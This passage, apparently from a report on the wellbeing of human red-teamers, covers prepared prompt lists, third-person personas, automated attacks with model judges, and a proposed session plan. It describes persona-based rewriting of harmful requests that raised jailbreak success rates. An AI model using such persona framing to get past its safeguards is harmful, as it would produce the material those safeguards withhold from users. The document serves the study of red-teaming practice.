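Two of the red-teamers Zhang and colleagues interviewed sent a model prompts from a prepared list and evaluated its replies. They hadn't come up with the prompts themselves, which one of them found reassuring. A company can build such a list from old attacks, public test sets or prompts that other staff wrote.

The only evidence that this helps is one person's comment. Prepared prompts might not remove guilt completely, because the red-teamer still chooses to send them. Some participants in Slater and colleagues' experiment felt bad about giving shocks to a virtual woman, even though they hadn't devised the test or chosen the punishment.

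A prepared list also finds fewer new problems. Developers can train a model to refuse the prompts on a known list, so a good score may be weak evidence of how the model would handle an attack that nobody has tried. Many attacks also take several turns, and a fixed prompt can't be adjusted to the model's replies. Lists are best for checking whether an update has brought back an old flaw, and for finding weak spots that a person can then explore.

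If a company has only its one or two most inventive red-teamers write the list of harmful prompts, the others feel less guilty, but the people chosen spend all week writing them. Sharing the job would be fairer and would probably produce a more varied list.

### Describing the character in the third person

In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) asked 11 people who test generative AI for a living to try a tool that uses personas, which are short descriptions of imagined users. The tester writes a persona, a language model rewrites a harmful request as that person might make it, and the tester can edit the result.

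All but one participant wrote a persona about themselves, usually with details such as their hobbies or where they grew up. When they wrote in the third person, they tended to invent experts, such as a spy named Jake who had posed as an English teacher in Moscow. They were more willing to push towards sensitive material in the third person. One participant said the third person felt more like an experiment, whereas "Writing 'I' felt too close and I kept pulling back."

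This suggests that the third person creates some distance from the role, but the study didn't measure distress. The personas also differed in more than the pronoun. It may feel wrong to make a dangerous request as yourself, say a software developer who likes rock climbing, but natural to make it as a spy. If so, the benefit comes from inventing a character unlike yourself, and writing "he" about one with your own job and childhood might not help much.

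A theory about sex work, a very different job, suggests when such distance might stop helping. Sather (2026) argues in *Persona-mediated dissociation* that sex workers' invented work identities can shield them from the job's demands, but may cause distress when they use the identity for too long or can't get out of it. Sather also cites research in which sex workers were more likely to remember work as if watching themselves from outside. Psychologists associate such memories with less distress, but also with emotional detachment. Nobody has tested the theory, even in sex workers, but it is a reason to combine third-person personas with a limit on time in the role and a routine for leaving it.

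Distance could also harm writers by removing a reluctance that protects them. The participant who kept pulling back may have been avoiding prompts that would be troubling to remember. Writing in the third person, they might produce something much worse and feel ashamed of it that evening. An employer could reduce this risk by deciding in advance how extreme the prompts need to be, instead of letting people continue for as long as they feel comfortable.

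An invented character may behave less like a real user, which is a drawback for testing. Deng and colleagues recognise this trade-off, and one of their participants thought most of the rewritten prompts sounded like outsiders describing a group rather than members of it. A company testing how its chatbot treats disabled users, for example, may still need disabled testers who write as themselves.

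The tool also helped separate the writer from the role. Participants could describe Jake as "he" and let the model write as Jake. A red-teamer without such a tool can plan in the third person but usually still has to write to the chatbot in the first person.

When people write personas in the first person, the tool can have the opposite effect. One participant wrote as a product designer, and the model produced a request for a speech undermining the needs of disabled people. The participant was pleasantly surprised that the prompt worked, but someone else might be disturbed to see the model turn a description of them into a bigoted request.

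### Having a model write the prompts

Automated red-teaming goes further, because models write the attacks and judge whether they worked. Deng and colleagues also ran their method this way. GPT-4o used personas to rewrite up to 150 harmful requests from a public collection. The researchers sent the rewritten prompts to six models, and GPT-4o judged the replies. With personas, the attacks succeeded more often than those from an existing automated method, and the prompts stayed varied.

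People still have to choose the starting requests, check the judging model and decide what to do about the flaws. Suppose a red-teamer used to make eight attempts in a session, and a system now makes 5,000 overnight. If the judging model gives 100 of them uncertain scores, the red-teamer spends the next day reading those conversations.

This red-teamer now works much like a content moderator. They should feel less guilt about writing harmful material, and they have no character to step out of, but they now read far more of that material and no longer know what they will see next. Exposure limits, blurring and labelled batches would suit this work much better than they suit prompt-writing, although the evidence that they help is no stronger than it is for moderators.

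Reviewing can cause its own guilt. A reviewer who marks a dangerous reply as safe may feel responsible if it later hurts someone. Models can also make reviewing harder. One content worker described running the same classification prompt four times on a list of terms and wondered how to reconcile the results if they differed. If a company sends every disagreement to a person, an inconsistent model judge will give people more to read.

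Automation may also leave people with the most disturbing work. They may have to write the prompts that need personal experience of abuse or prejudice, or that a commercial model refuses to write. Even if automation reduces the total amount of severe material, each remaining red-teamer could get more of it. The figures below are invented to show how.

| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
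| Red-teamers, at ten hours a week each | 10 | 2 |
| Hours on milder material | 80 | 8 |
| Hours on severe material | 20 | 12 |
| Severe hours per person | 2 | 6 |

The team spends 40 per cent less time on severe material, but each remaining person spends three times as much. If the company kept all ten people and gave them other work for the rest of their hours, each would spend 1.2 hours a week on that material. Whether automation protects red-teamers therefore depends partly on what the company does with the time saved. Gillespie and colleagues worry that automation will make the remaining human work less visible and draw money away from the wellbeing of the people who do it.

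Deng and colleagues' study gives some idea of how much people still write when a model helps them. Participants took about 17 actions each, and 60 per cent of these were writing or editing prompts by hand, or about 46 per cent excluding a first session in which they had no tool. People who edited the model's prompts more had more successful attacks, with a correlation of 0.79 (95 per cent interval 0.35 to 0.94), though each edit may simply have given them another chance to succeed. Participants broadly agreed that the tool shouldn't replace human red-teamers.

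These figures don't measure what share of prompts people write at AI companies in 2026. The study invited people to edit prompts, lasted about an hour, and used GPT-4o, which is much weaker than current models. Newer models may need less help. A company could find out by recording which prompts people wrote from scratch, which they edited, and which a model wrote alone.

Edited prompts deserve their own category because editing can also be authorship. A red-teamer who changes a model's vague insult into one that would really hurt has written the hurtful part. But sharing the work with a model may make it feel different. One of Deng and colleagues' participants said that using the tool "felt less like adversarial work and more like collaborative brainstorming". Researchers could usefully test whether people who edit prompts feel less guilty than people who write them from scratch.

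### An example session

The following session is an untested proposal that combines several of these protections with some from earlier sections. The red-teamer tests whether a chatbot would help a man threaten his former partner. The session lasts 90 minutes, the typical stretch for red-teamers in Zhang and colleagues' survey.

The outline borrows from rules for simulated patients. *The Association of Standardized Patient Educators (ASPE) Standards of Best Practice (SOBP)* (Lewis, Bohnert and colleagues, 2017) recommends that organisers screen people for each role, let them opt out, brief them, agree with them on how to stop, set aside time for de-roling or debriefing, and watch for harm afterwards. The standards are based on expert agreement and don't show that these steps prevent distress.

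| When | Step | What it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| The day before | Consent and choice of topic | Roles too close to the writer's life, and prompts they think it wrong to write |
| 0 to 10 minutes | Briefing | Feeling solely responsible, and going further than the test needs |
| 10 to 15 minutes | Setting up the character | Confusing the character with oneself |
| 15 to 30 minutes | Prepared prompts | Unnecessary writing |
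| 30 to 60 minutes | Original prompts, with a check halfway | Hidden distress |
| 60 to 75 minutes | Grading | Unnecessary reading |
| 75 to 80 minutes | De-roling | Staying in character after work |
| 80 to 90 minutes | Optional debriefing | Shame and isolation |
| The next day and a week later | Private follow-up | Harm that appears late or that nobody reports |

The day before a task, the team lead describes it, including how violent the replies might be. The red-teamer can choose another topic without losing pay or giving a reason, so someone who has been stalked doesn't have to disclose it. This works only if the lead has another topic to offer.

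At the briefing, the lead explains the purpose, sets the scenario and decides how extreme the threats need to be. The red-teamer decides how the character talks. *Pre-roling* (Iuul, Dieckmann and Bruun, 2026) recommends a similar division for simulated patients, based on the idea that a director is responsible for a play's story and meaning and the actor for the character. This division would also let the red-teamer truthfully say that someone else had asked for such threats.

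The two then agree on a word that ends the session, and the red-teamer notes their own warning signs. Pendse and colleagues describe a method for this from conflict photography, which covers changes in behaviour, emotions, beliefs about the work, and the body. One person might drink more after a bad day, while another might stop seeing the point of the job or feel sick.

Next, the red-teamer opens a separate computer profile and describes the character in the third person, giving him a name, age and job different from their own. To learn how such men talk, they read a colleague's one-page summary instead of searching forums for examples.

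The red-teamer starts with prepared prompts and writes new ones only where those have failed or suggested a weakness. Halfway through the writing, the lead asks whether they want to continue, because people may not stop on their own. At a Danish simulation centre, Iuul and colleagues found that simulated patients played down the risks to themselves and worried more about spoiling the illusion. A red-teamer who is close to breaking a model may be just as reluctant to interrupt the attack.

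During grading, the software first shows whether the chatbot complied, so the red-teamer reads in full only the conversations that need it. Afterward, they close the profile, stand up, and name something they plan to do that evening as themselves.

The red-teamer debriefs with a colleague who writes similar prompts. They talk about how the session felt but not about the wording of the prompts. Debriefing is optional because talking makes some people feel worse.

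Everyone gets the follow-up questions, whether or not they seemed upset. Gillespie and colleagues criticise organisers who called their red-teaming events safe because nobody had used the on-call therapists, since people who need help don't always ask for it. The questions cover guilt, intrusive memories and thoughts that seem to belong to the character. An outside counsellor reads the answers, and the employer sees only team averages.

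The main drawback of these steps is that they leave only 60 of the 90 minutes for writing and grading. At eleven minutes an attempt, as in Kim and colleagues' study, the red-teamer would make about five attempts instead of eight. Prepared prompts should be quicker, and a team working on the same topic all week could shorten the later briefings. The right to refuse a topic takes almost no time, so a tight schedule is no reason to drop it. To find out which of the slower steps are worth keeping, an employer could leave out one at a time for a random half of the sessions and compare the two halves' answers to the follow-up questions.
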